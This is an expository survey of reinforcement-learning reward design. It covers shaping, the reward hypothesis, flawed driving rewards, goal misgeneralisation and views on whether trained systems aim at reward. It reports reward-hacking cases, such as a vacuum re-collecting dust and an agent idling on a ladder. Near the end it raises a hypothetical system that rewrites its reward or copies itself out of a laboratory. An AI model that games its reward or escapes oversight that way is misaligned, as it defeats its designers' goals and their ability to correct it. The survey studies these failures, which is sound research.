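Wiewiora showed what a potential does to a Q-learner by comparing two learners. One receives the shaping reward, and the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s. Given the same experiences, both change their estimates by the same amounts. Suppose the can-collecting robot has γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and the potentials are 5 for a high battery and 3 for a low one. It searches, finds one can, and its battery drops from high to low. The shaped learner, with all its estimates at 0, receives 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −1.3, so its estimate for searching with a high battery moves by −0.65, from 0 to −0.65. The unshaped learner starts with estimates of 5 for a high battery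 and 3 for a low one. Its error is also 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −1.3, so its estimate also moves by −0.65, from 5 to 4.35.

The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as most standard methods do. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

The learner's starting estimates affect how it explores. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) describe a result that Koenig and Simmons proved in 1993 for tasks without randomness. If all estimates start at 0 and only the goal gives a reward, the learner has nothing to guide it until it reaches the goal by chance, which can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states. If every step instead gives a reward of −1, the estimate for each action the learner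 tries drops below 0, so untried actions look better and it explores systematically. The time then grows only with the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

Sowerby and colleagues drew about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, and found that 5,000 of them made the intended policy optimal. They trained a Q-learner on each of the 5,000 for 10,000 steps and counted how often its preferred action was the intended one. The counts varied widely, even though all 5,000 rewards had the same optimal policy. Learning tended to be fast when the intended policy would stay optimal under a much lower discount factor, because the learner can then identify the best action without looking as far ahead.

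They turned this into a method that searches for a reward with a low threshold of this kind and a clear gap between the best and second-best actions. For the same grid, the usual reward is −0.04 per step, +1 at the goal and −1 in the lava. Their method produced −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the learner preferred the intended action 88,364 times with the new reward and 83,666 times with the usual one.

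Their tests on a chain of 60 states show that bonuses chosen by instinct can slow learning. When they made every third state a subgoal with a reward of −0.7 instead of the usual −1, the learner was slower than with no subgoals. It was faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal. A reward that differed at every state could help a great deal or do badly, depending on the values chosen, even though the intended policy was optimal in both cases.

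Even a perfect potential can fail if the starting values are wrong. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, which makes every optimal action worth 0 and every other action worth less. The learner quickly found a good route when its estimates started at 0, but had not settled on one after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Starting at 1, it had to try every action in every cell, perhaps several times, before it could distinguish them by their estimates, while starting at −1, it tended to stick with whichever poor action it tried first.

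Their remedy is to shift the potential by a constant, which adds a number b to every reward except the last. In mountain car, they used the car's speed as the potential and trained a neural network ten times at each setting. The agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and it did best with b = 1, which cancels the −1 reward per step. The remedy runs into the problem with endings described above. On a grid where each step gave a reward of −1, the correct shift made any ending attractive to the agent, including reaching the time limit. In some runs the agent found the goal very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a spot where time had once run out.

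These are small tasks, and the advantage of potentials may look different on a large one. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds, controlling ten leg joints. They compared three rewards:

- a baseline that paid mainly for matching the commanded speed and turning rate
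- the baseline plus direct bonuses at every step for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs
- the baseline plus the same three bonuses turned into potentials, so that the robot earned them for improving its posture and not for holding it

Jeon and colleagues trained each version ten times and scored every run on the baseline reward. The potentials made learning only slightly faster and the final score only slightly higher. The speed gain may have been small because the baseline already gave the robot feedback at every step. The gain in consistency was more noticeable, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct bonuses and 2.025 for the baseline alone. The potentials also needed less careful tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each bonus from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, a heavy direct bonus made the robot run worse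 for the sake of its posture, while the potential versions changed far less.

In this experiment, Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term because training was otherwise unstable. The learner itself discounted at 0.99, so strictly the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. Under the correct formula, staying in a state with potential Φ earns (γ − 1)Φ, which is negative when Φ is positive, so even a small improvement can be penalised. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 10, any gain in potential of less than about 0.1 earns a negative shaping reward. The learner gets the difference back later, but early in training its value estimates don't include that.

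The choice of potential also affects learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) registered their predictions in advance, then trained a neural network to cross a grid with lava using a view of only the small square around it. A potential based on walking distance to the goal sped up learning, raising the area under the learning curve by 0.27 to 0.39. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training, presumably because the straight line often leads through it. With a bonus that did not come from a potential, none of 20 runs learned the task. On another grid, some runs with the walking-distance potential got stuck in loops and never learned. The theorem did not rule this out, because it only guarantees that the optimal policies stay the same, and looping was not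 optimal there.

### Can a reward express every goal?

Modifying a reward safely requires a reward that already describes the task, and such a reward may not always exist. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton formulated in 2004, holds that it does, since everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a reward can specify, using a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a learner, Bob, to maximise. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through. Her reward must be Markov, which means it can depend only on the present state, the action and the next state. This is the standard kind of reward and the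 only kind discussed so far in this section. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

Suppose an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. No reward can specify this behaviour if the state is only the agent's position, because the reward for a step can't depend on which way the agent moved before.

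A smaller example allows a complete proof. Suppose Bob walks back and forth between two rooms, and in each room his policy either turns the light on or turns it off. Alice wants exactly one of the rooms lit and does not care which. The state is the room he is in. Let the rewards be a₁ for on and a₀ for off in room A, and b₁ and b₀ in room B, with any discount for the second room already included. Per round trip, the four possible policies earn:

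- only A lit: a₁ + b₀
- only B lit: a₀ + b₁
- both lit: a₁ + b₁
- neither lit: a₀ + b₀

The first two lines add up to a₁ + a₀ + b₁ + b₀, and so do the last two. Whatever numbers Alice picks, the two policies she wants therefore can't both earn more than the two she doesn't want. If she makes the two she wants optimal, the other two become optimal as well.

Such cases are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. The procedure needs a full description of the environment, because a task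 can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both.

Alice can solve her problem with the lights by adding to the state whether the other light is on, so that the reward can be 1 when exactly one is lit. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point with a ranking that has the same pattern, which no Markov reward can produce but a reward machine can. A reward machine is a reward function with a small memory of what has already happened.

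### What a goal must be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the learner observed and did, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

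- completeness: for any two options, one is preferred or they are equally good
- transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C
- independence: mixing both options with the same chance of some third outcome does not change which is preferred
- continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B

These four conditions are enough to give every history a number, its utility, such that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. The reward at each step can then be defined as the change in utility at that step, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But computing this reward may require remembering everything that has happened so far.

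A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. When the same event t is placed before two histories, the difference in their values must be multiplied by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. The utility of t followed by h is then r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), where r(t) is the reward for t and u(h) is the utility of h. They proved that a Markov reward exists exactly when all five conditions hold. The discount factor may have to vary between events, so the usual fixed γ is not always enough.

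Alice's preferences about the lights violate the fifth condition. She wants Bob to leave room B dark if he lit room A, and to light B if he left A dark. The earlier event reverses her preference, which multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't do. Abel and colleagues gave another type of counterexample, in which Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the start, because the two policies lead to identical histories and the researchers see no goal that could distinguish between them.

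Some goals that engineers use fail other conditions. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking no more than one on average. Plan A delivers 5 and breaks 1, while plan B delivers 9 and breaks 2, so A is better because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot follows its plan or stays at home. On average, it delivers 2.5 parcels and breaks 0.5 with A, and delivers 4.5 and breaks 1 with B. B is now within the limit and delivers more, so it is better. This reversal violates independence, and no single reward reproduces the preference. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same reversal and conclude that this kind of limit is not a goal in their sense.

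A critic can reply that this avoids the difficulty by definition. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to completeness because writing a reward forces a comparison between values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They also object that independence excludes goals that are sensitive to risk. They conclude that researchers should know what they give up when they write a reward and be open to other ways of describing goals. They concede that the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, since its purpose was to organise thinking and it led to much of the field's success. The dispute is not between two fixed camps, since David Abel is an author of all three papers.

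Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly reply that most of the failures above, including the lights and some risk-sensitive goals, disappear once the state records enough of the past. But the more history the state contains, the more situations the learner has to learn about separately, and if the state has to contain everything, the hypothesis loses most of its practical value.

Their answer on completeness is weaker. They can point out that a machine choosing between two incomparable goods has to do something, and that whatever it does will fit some ranking. But the designer may have had no such ranking in mind, in which case the reward function adds one that wasn't part of the goal. A taxi company that wants its driverless cars to be safe, punctual and economical has to decide how many minutes of delay a small reduction in risk is worth. If nobody at the company has an opinion, the programmer's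 choice of weights decides the trade-off.

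## What does a designer assume about the world when writing a reward?

A designer who weighs delay against risk can see the choice they are making. Other choices are easier to miss because they are assumptions about the world, such as that a floor is not slippery. If the assumption is wrong, the reward can favour the wrong behaviour even though the designer knew exactly what they wanted.

### A reward table corrected by hand

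*Learning motor primitives on a small crawling robot using Q-Learning*, a student project, records one such belief in detail. The robot has one arm with two motors, and two free-turning wheels that measure how far it has moved. Each motor has seven positions, so the arm has 49 postures. To train the robot in simulation, the students recorded the wheel readings for moves between neighbouring postures. The readings were noisy, so they repeated the measurements and put the results in a table of rewards.

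The students then edited the table, assuming that if moving from posture A to posture B earns x, moving back earns −x, since on flat ground the reverse of a movement that carries the robot forward should carry it backward. In the edited table, going from posture 1 to 2 earns −400 and going back earns +400. In the measured table, which they also published, the same movements earn −170.29 and +10.52. They report that the assumption failed in practice, especially on slippery floors, and that it was "completely wrong" on a football field, where the grass leans in one direction.

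Under the assumption, every back-and-forth movement adds up to zero, but longer loops can still produce a net gain or loss. In the edited table, the loop 0, 7, 8, 1, 0 earns −250 − 452 + 309 + 405 = +12, and the reverse loop earns −12. In the measured table, the same loop loses about 147 in one direction and 83 in the other.

The simulated robot learned to crawl by repeating a loop of six moves through postures 18, 17, 10, 3, 4 and 11. Each round earns 221 in the edited table but loses about 172 in the measured one. Rocking between postures 17 and 18 gains 3 per swing in the measured table and nothing in the edited one. That gain may be sensor noise, but any error in a fixed table recurs on every visit, so a learner could keep earning the 3 indefinitely.

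The students set two more numbers by hand. Some moves are impossible because a motor is already at the end of its range. The students gave these moves a reward of −15,000 rather than 0, a value they found by trial and error, to stop the learner from getting stuck there. They also subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for every action to encourage short sequences. The learner found the best sequence within 5,000 steps when this penalty was 50, but not when it was 10.

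The penalty on each move can't have changed which sequence was best, because the task never ends and the penalty lowers every sequence's average reward per move by the same amount. The six-move crawl earns 221/6, or 36.8 per move. A longer version that continues through postures 5, 12 and 19 earns 284/8, or 35.5. The gap is 1.3 per move whether the penalty is 0, 10 or 50.

So the cost must have affected learning, probably because all the learner's estimates started at 0. With a cost of 10, even a mediocre crawl earns a positive amount, and the learner may keep repeating it. With a cost of 50, even the best crawl loses about 13 per move, so untried actions, still estimated at 0, look better. However, the students show only one result for each cost, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

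### Beliefs that a reward takes for granted

The students assumed that the ground would behave the same way everywhere. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives a simpler example of a reward that depends on the surroundings staying the same. A learner on a grid gets 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. This fails if somebody moves the goal or if the designer was wrong about which steps lead there. A reward of −1 for every step until the learner arrives does not require the designer to know the way.

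Designers also assume that the sensor measures what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner earns reward for the dust it collects, although its owner wants a clean floor. Even if the sensor counts dust perfectly, the vacuum cleaner can earn more reward by ejecting the dust and collecting it again.

A learner gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out. If a driving reward measures only progress, the car may accelerate and brake hard because the reward doesn't include passengers' comfort. The designer therefore has to specify what the learner should avoid as well as what it should do. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) try to reduce this burden by adding a reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. For example, a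 robot that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it receives less reward.

This extra reward could lead the robot to stop somebody from eating a sandwich, because serving that sandwich is a possible future task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore ignore any task that would also have become impossible under a default, such as the robot doing nothing. They showed that this removes the incentive to interfere when events involve no chance, and tested it on small grids. But the designer has to choose the default, and doing nothing is a poor choice for a car on a motorway.

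A reward may also work only if attempts end where the designer expects. Knox lists a driving reward that Wang and colleagues published in 2020. An attempt ends with +100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision or running out of time, −10 for running a red light or −1 for being in the wrong lane. Ignoring rewards given during the drive, a car that can't arrive in time scores higher if it commits a traffic offence, because the penalty is smaller than for running out of time. Knox does not report that the trained car did this.

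The discount factor sets a similar limit. Driving programs often choose an action every tenth of a second. At that rate, with γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away is discounted to a tenth of its value, and one 69 seconds away to a thousandth. A designer who uses this value for a car assumes that events more than about a minute away hardly matter.

Designers also often reward progress as a proxy for success. On an empty track, a reward for progress favours a fast lap, but Sony's racing car could also earn it by trailing a fast opponent. Its designers therefore added the reward for overtaking. They also penalised leaving the track, hitting walls and losing traction, and tried to capture racing's loosely defined rules of sportsmanship. Mathewson quotes them as saying they "spent a lot of time trying to figure out" what to change.

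### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked how well published rewards matched what people want from a self-driving car. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, end conditions and step length, so they filled the gaps by writing to the papers' authors.

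Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards they studied, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. In an example from Knox's slides, the car that crashes receives +1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for the crash, for a total of 3, while the parked car receives 0. In a reward that Min and colleagues published in 2019, a car receives up to 1 per step for speed and −10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed cancel out the penalty for a collision.

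The other two rewards make parking better than a certain crash, but they may still encourage too much risk. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten and succeeds on the rest has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than it would earn by staying parked. Driving has the higher expected return whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If the designer wants the car to stay parked unless it crashes on fewer than one trip in a million, the reward for a crash has to be about −10 million.

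Knox and colleagues converted these thresholds into kilometres per collision and compared them with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. A car could meet even the strictest of the nine thresholds while crashing 2,000 times as often as those drivers. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Discounting would usually lower the thresholds further, because a crash at the end of a drive would be discounted more than the progress before it.

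A large crash penalty might teach an unskilled car never to move. Knox and colleagues say a designer can avoid this without settling for a small penalty, either by starting training from a competent policy or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Raising the penalty over time requires the designer to keep the true reward separate from the temporary one. Thirteen of the 19 papers added rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the papers examined in detail used such additions, and none of the eight described them separately from the true reward.

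These were research systems from 2021 or earlier, so the audit doesn't show how companies with driverless cars on the road design their rewards. The checks are also hard to apply fully. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and called it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a task as complex as driving.

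### When a means becomes an end

Designers have good reason to reward progress and other useful steps, because rewarding only the final result can make learning very slow. According to Mathewson, when OpenAI based its Dota system's reward only on winning and losing, training was about ten times slower and levelled off partway through.

Rewarding a useful step as if it were good in itself can still have severe consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this in an environment with three states. The learner spends a long time in a common state, where the reward is 0. It then reaches a halfway state, where it gets a reward of -1 per step and can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state.

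Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the goal earns 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer then gives the halfway state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. A full round now earns 105, or 1.03 per step, but staying halfway earns 5 per step, so the best policy under this reward is to stay there forever. That policy earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst result possible in this environment. Even a halfway reward of 1, which is 1% of the goal's reward, is enough to cause this.

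Marklund and colleagues say an environment is prone to this failure when the learner can't visit the rewarding states often but can easily return to, or stay in, a state that is useful only as a step towards them. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they point to similar cases in more complex environments. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward had to use a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

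That reward was a model trained on human judgments. People who compare short clips may prefer the one that looks more promising, but the usual training method assumes they prefer the one that has already earned more reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people choose the more promising option according to a simple model, and they compare single steps, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. If a designer knows that a state is only a means to an end, a potential is safer than a direct reward, because with a potential, staying in the same state earns nothing extra.

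### Finding faults by trial and error

Designers find most faults by training a policy, watching what it does and changing the reward. All eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% of them did too.

Booth and colleagues studied reward design on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner has 200 steps and should be not hungry for as many of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward in this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

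One study compared 5,196 rewards across different learning methods and settings. A reward that worked well with one method or discount factor could work badly with another, and the rankings of the rewards had little or no correlation from one setting to the next. A designer who adjusts a reward until training succeeds may therefore only be fitting it to one learning method.

They then asked 30 experts to train the best learner they could. Of these, 68% chose a reward that was overfitted in this way. One tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard deep-learning method, then submitted a different one that scored 1,031 with the same method. More seriously, 53% submitted rewards whose optimal policies did not do the task well when the food and water were far apart.

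Most of the experts (83%) ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed and gave the better ones higher numbers. One chose 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the best policy when the food is 15 steps from the water is to keep drinking and hardly ever eat, even though the ranking looks reasonable. If the learner reaches the food without getting thirsty, it earns 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 on the way. It can then eat for about ten steps, earning 10, before it has to walk back hungry and thirsty, losing 15. The trip earns −0.5 over 40 steps, while staying by the water earns nearly 0.3 per step, or about 12 over the same time.

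Trial and error would reveal this fault only if training found that policy while the designer was watching. It can also hide a fault, because a learner that hasn't yet found the best policy may behave as the designer wants. The designer may then train the final version for longer than the test versions and get different behaviour. Knox and colleagues still think trial and error is useful for adjusting a separate shaping reward, and for correcting the reward when the learner's behaviour shows designers that they had misunderstood what they wanted.

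Language models can now do much of this work by writing a reward as code, reading the results of training and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods and tests 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two of the paper's authors who watched videos of the policies judged all nine unnatural. The benchmark was partly at fault, since hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward.

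A camera doesn't measure force, so some faults can't be seen on video. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The two raters' judgments of whether a task was done matched the benchmark closely for simple handling tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but only weakly for assistive tasks (0.36), though two raters are very few.

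*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) estimates how often machine-written rewards fail. Across 20 tasks for robot hands, 10.4% of the rewards written by Eureka, a well-known reward-writing system, let the learner score highly while failing the task, and another 21.2% gave it no useful guidance. For a second system, URDP, the figures were 4.7% and 12.6%. The paper argues for its own competing method.

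### Treating the reward as evidence

Inverse reward design is meant to handle situations the designer never thought of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment they had in mind, and remain uncertain about everything else.

In the paper's main example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps with dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice forgot to mention. If her reward gives lava a value of 0, a robot that follows it literally will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest route.

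The method starts from an assumption about how Alice chose her reward:

probability of the written reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) reflects how good a reward designer Alice is thought to be. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the probability of each possible true reward. The training maps had no lava, so possible true rewards that punish, ignore or favour lava all fit the evidence equally well.

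The robot must also act cautiously under this uncertainty. Suppose each square of dirt is worth −1. A shortcut crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses ten squares of dirt. If a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or 20, the shortcut is worth −44, −4 or 36. Its average is −4, better than the detour's −10, so a robot that maximises the average still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case instead, so it takes the detour.

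Another test used a robot with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the new maps, lava matched the target on one sensor and grass on the other. Training hadn't shown which sensor Alice meant the robot to rely on, so it went to a target that registered as one on both. The method reliably avoided the lava in these simple tests. It also worked when each square gave only raw measurements and the designer's reward was fitted directly to them. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known types, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

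Planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid good surprises too, such as a pot of gold in place of the lava. The possibilities it considers must also include the true reward, or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer follow-up questions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people wrote a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combined these rewards into a range of possible true rewards. This gives the robot more evidence, but only about environments that somebody thought to include.

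Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in training, so it can't correct a reward that was already wrong there. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, makes the same assumption. A robot that worked out the best policy for the expert's hungry-learner reward would treat that reward as evidence that the expert wanted it to stay by the water. Booth and colleagues still see their results as support for inverse reward design, because the experts seemed to write rewards as rough signals of what they wanted rather than exact specifications.

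### Writing the assumptions down

A designer can also write down their assumptions so that others can challenge them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, meant for regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups as well as engineers. The document records what a system optimises, which measures its designers considered, and why they thought their choices were appropriate. It also covers how far ahead the system plans, what information it leaves out, and how it interacts with other learning systems.

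*Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a report template that also covers the people affected, the tests and the plans for maintenance. The template ends with a change log, because a system can alter the surroundings its designers took for granted. If a news service recommends whatever gets the most clicks, for example, editors may start writing more sensational headlines, which changes a supply of articles that the designers had treated as fixed. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are hard to predict, so they want designers to keep updating the report after release.

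A Reward Report can only include assumptions that someone has noticed. Writing an assumption down doesn't test whether it is true, but it lets other people check it. The students with the crawling robot published both tables and stated the rule they had used to edit one of them, so anyone can see that one pair of entries breaks that rule. Moving from posture 14 to 15 and moving from 15 to 14 both earn −390.

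## Does the reward alone settle what is learned?

Many of the rewards in the previous section favoured the wrong behaviour, such as crashing instead of parking or drinking instead of eating. Finding such a fault involves working out which policy earns the most reward and assuming that training will produce it. For small tasks, a theorem supports this assumption. Larger systems have no such guarantee, and experiments show that what they learn also depends on the situations they trained in and on what they could already do.

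### Where the reward does settle it

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan published the standard proof that Q-learning converges in 1992. It covers a table of estimates for a finite number of states and actions, in an environment whose rules don't change. The rewards must be bounded and the discount factor must be below 1. The two main conditions are that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and that its step sizes for each pair of state and action shrink so that they add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.

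For the estimate of an action's value to settle on its average reward, the step sizes must shrink, but not too fast. Suppose an action always earns 10 and its estimate starts at 0. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the estimate moves to 5, then 6.67, then 7.5, and keeps approaching 10. With 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it moves to 2.5, then 3.33, then 3.75, and never gets past 5. A step size that stays at 1/2 fails when rewards vary by chance. If the action earns 0 or 20 on a coin toss, each toss moves the estimate halfway to 0 or halfway to 20, so it never settles on the average of 10.

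Discounting makes the proof work. Each update relies on an estimate for the next state, which may be wrong, but it multiplies that estimate by γ. If no estimate is off by more than 100 and γ is 0.9, a full round of updates leaves no estimate off by more than 90, once chance has averaged out. After 44 rounds, the largest error is below 1. The starting estimates therefore stop mattering, and the result depends only on the reward, the environment and the discount factor. (If two actions tie for best, the theorem doesn't determine which one the learner takes.)

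Trying every action in every state is hard. Even backgammon has far too many positions for that, and a physical robot would damage its surroundings or, more likely, itself long before it finished. Large tasks also require neural networks, which don't keep a separate estimate for each state-action pair.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. To maximise that reward, it would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, predict mess from conversation and encourage young children to make less of it. The robot would need these abilities because the kitchen is complicated, even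 though the reward is only for cleanliness.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) replied that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a person has to add constraints, and more whenever a parakeet or a toddler joins the household. That person's intelligence then partly explains the robot's good behaviour. Glukhov also thinks it absurd to expect a robot to learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

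The destructive robot is a good objection to rewarding cleanliness, but not to the idea that reward determines behaviour, since the robot followed its reward perfectly. Glukhov's point about trial and error is a stronger objection to that idea, because a learner that can't safely try everything doesn't meet the conditions of the convergence theorem. Silver and colleagues describe what maximising reward would require, but leave open whether a particular training run will achieve that.

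A designer who sees unwanted behaviour needs to know where it came from. The learner may have found the best policy for a bad reward, in which case the reward needs to change. It may have learned something that only coincided with reward during training, in which case the reward may be fine and the training situations need more variety. Or the behaviour may have come from earlier training, and the reward only made it more frequent. Changing the reward may then do little, and the designer has to look at the system they started from.

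### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of an agent learning something that merely coincided with reward uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on many program-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right-hand end, and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new situation the learner keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what was rewarded.

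The designers had specified the reward correctly, giving it only for reaching the coin. Suppose the coin is worth 10. In every training level, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end both earn 10. Both policies are therefore optimal, and more training on the same levels cannot separate them. If a new level has the coin on a side platform, going to the coin earns 10 and going to the end earns 0. The reward did not determine which policy the agent would learn. The agent probably learned to run right because that is easier for a network to pick up than heading for a small object.

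A learner that stores its estimates in a table wouldn't have this problem, but only because it would have learned nothing about a new level. Designers use neural networks so that learning carries over to new situations, but a reward given only in the old situations can't fully specify how it should carry over. Adding some training levels with the coin elsewhere makes the failure less common, which fits this explanation.

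Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, finds the clearest examples of goal misgeneralisation in people. In *Reward Function Design*, he points out that many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. If the brain learns by reinforcement, as he assumes, taking such a drug would be good according to its reward function, but these people act on values they have already learned, according to which taking it is bad. Some people with an addiction even take a medicine such as naltrexone, which in effect edits their own reward.

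Avoiding the drug is sensible for the person, but Byrnes asks the reader to consider a programmer whose system avoids or rewrites a reward. Such a system is hard to predict because it chooses plans by its learned values, and the true reward corrects those values only after it has carried out a plan. If the plan is to copy itself out of the laboratory, the correction comes too late to prevent it.

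### Does a trained system aim at reward?

Alex Turner went further in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that trained systems will not, in general, care about reward at all. He calls a system a reward optimiser if, when it can have only one, it reliably chooses getting the reward over doing the task. For example, suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is a reward optimiser if it would rather have the button pressed than put the rubbish away.

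Turner expects the robot to turn out differently because, after each reward, the learning method strengthens whatever led the robot to act as it did, such as recognising rubbish, reaching for it and carrying it to the bin. Thoughts about the button played no part, so the method doesn't strengthen them. If the robot later discovers how the button works, it has no particular reason to press it. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away even has a reason to leave the button alone, since the reward from pressing it would gradually train the robot to press buttons.

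Turner answers the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training selects for reaching red objects too. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people want many other things.

He also explains why the convergence theorems don't worry him. He uses value iteration, a method that passes the value of each state back to the states leading to it. If an extremely rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, its value eventually spreads back to wherever the learner is, and the learner sets off to get it. This is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it requires the learner to account for every possibility, and a real learner that never tries the drug need not seek it.

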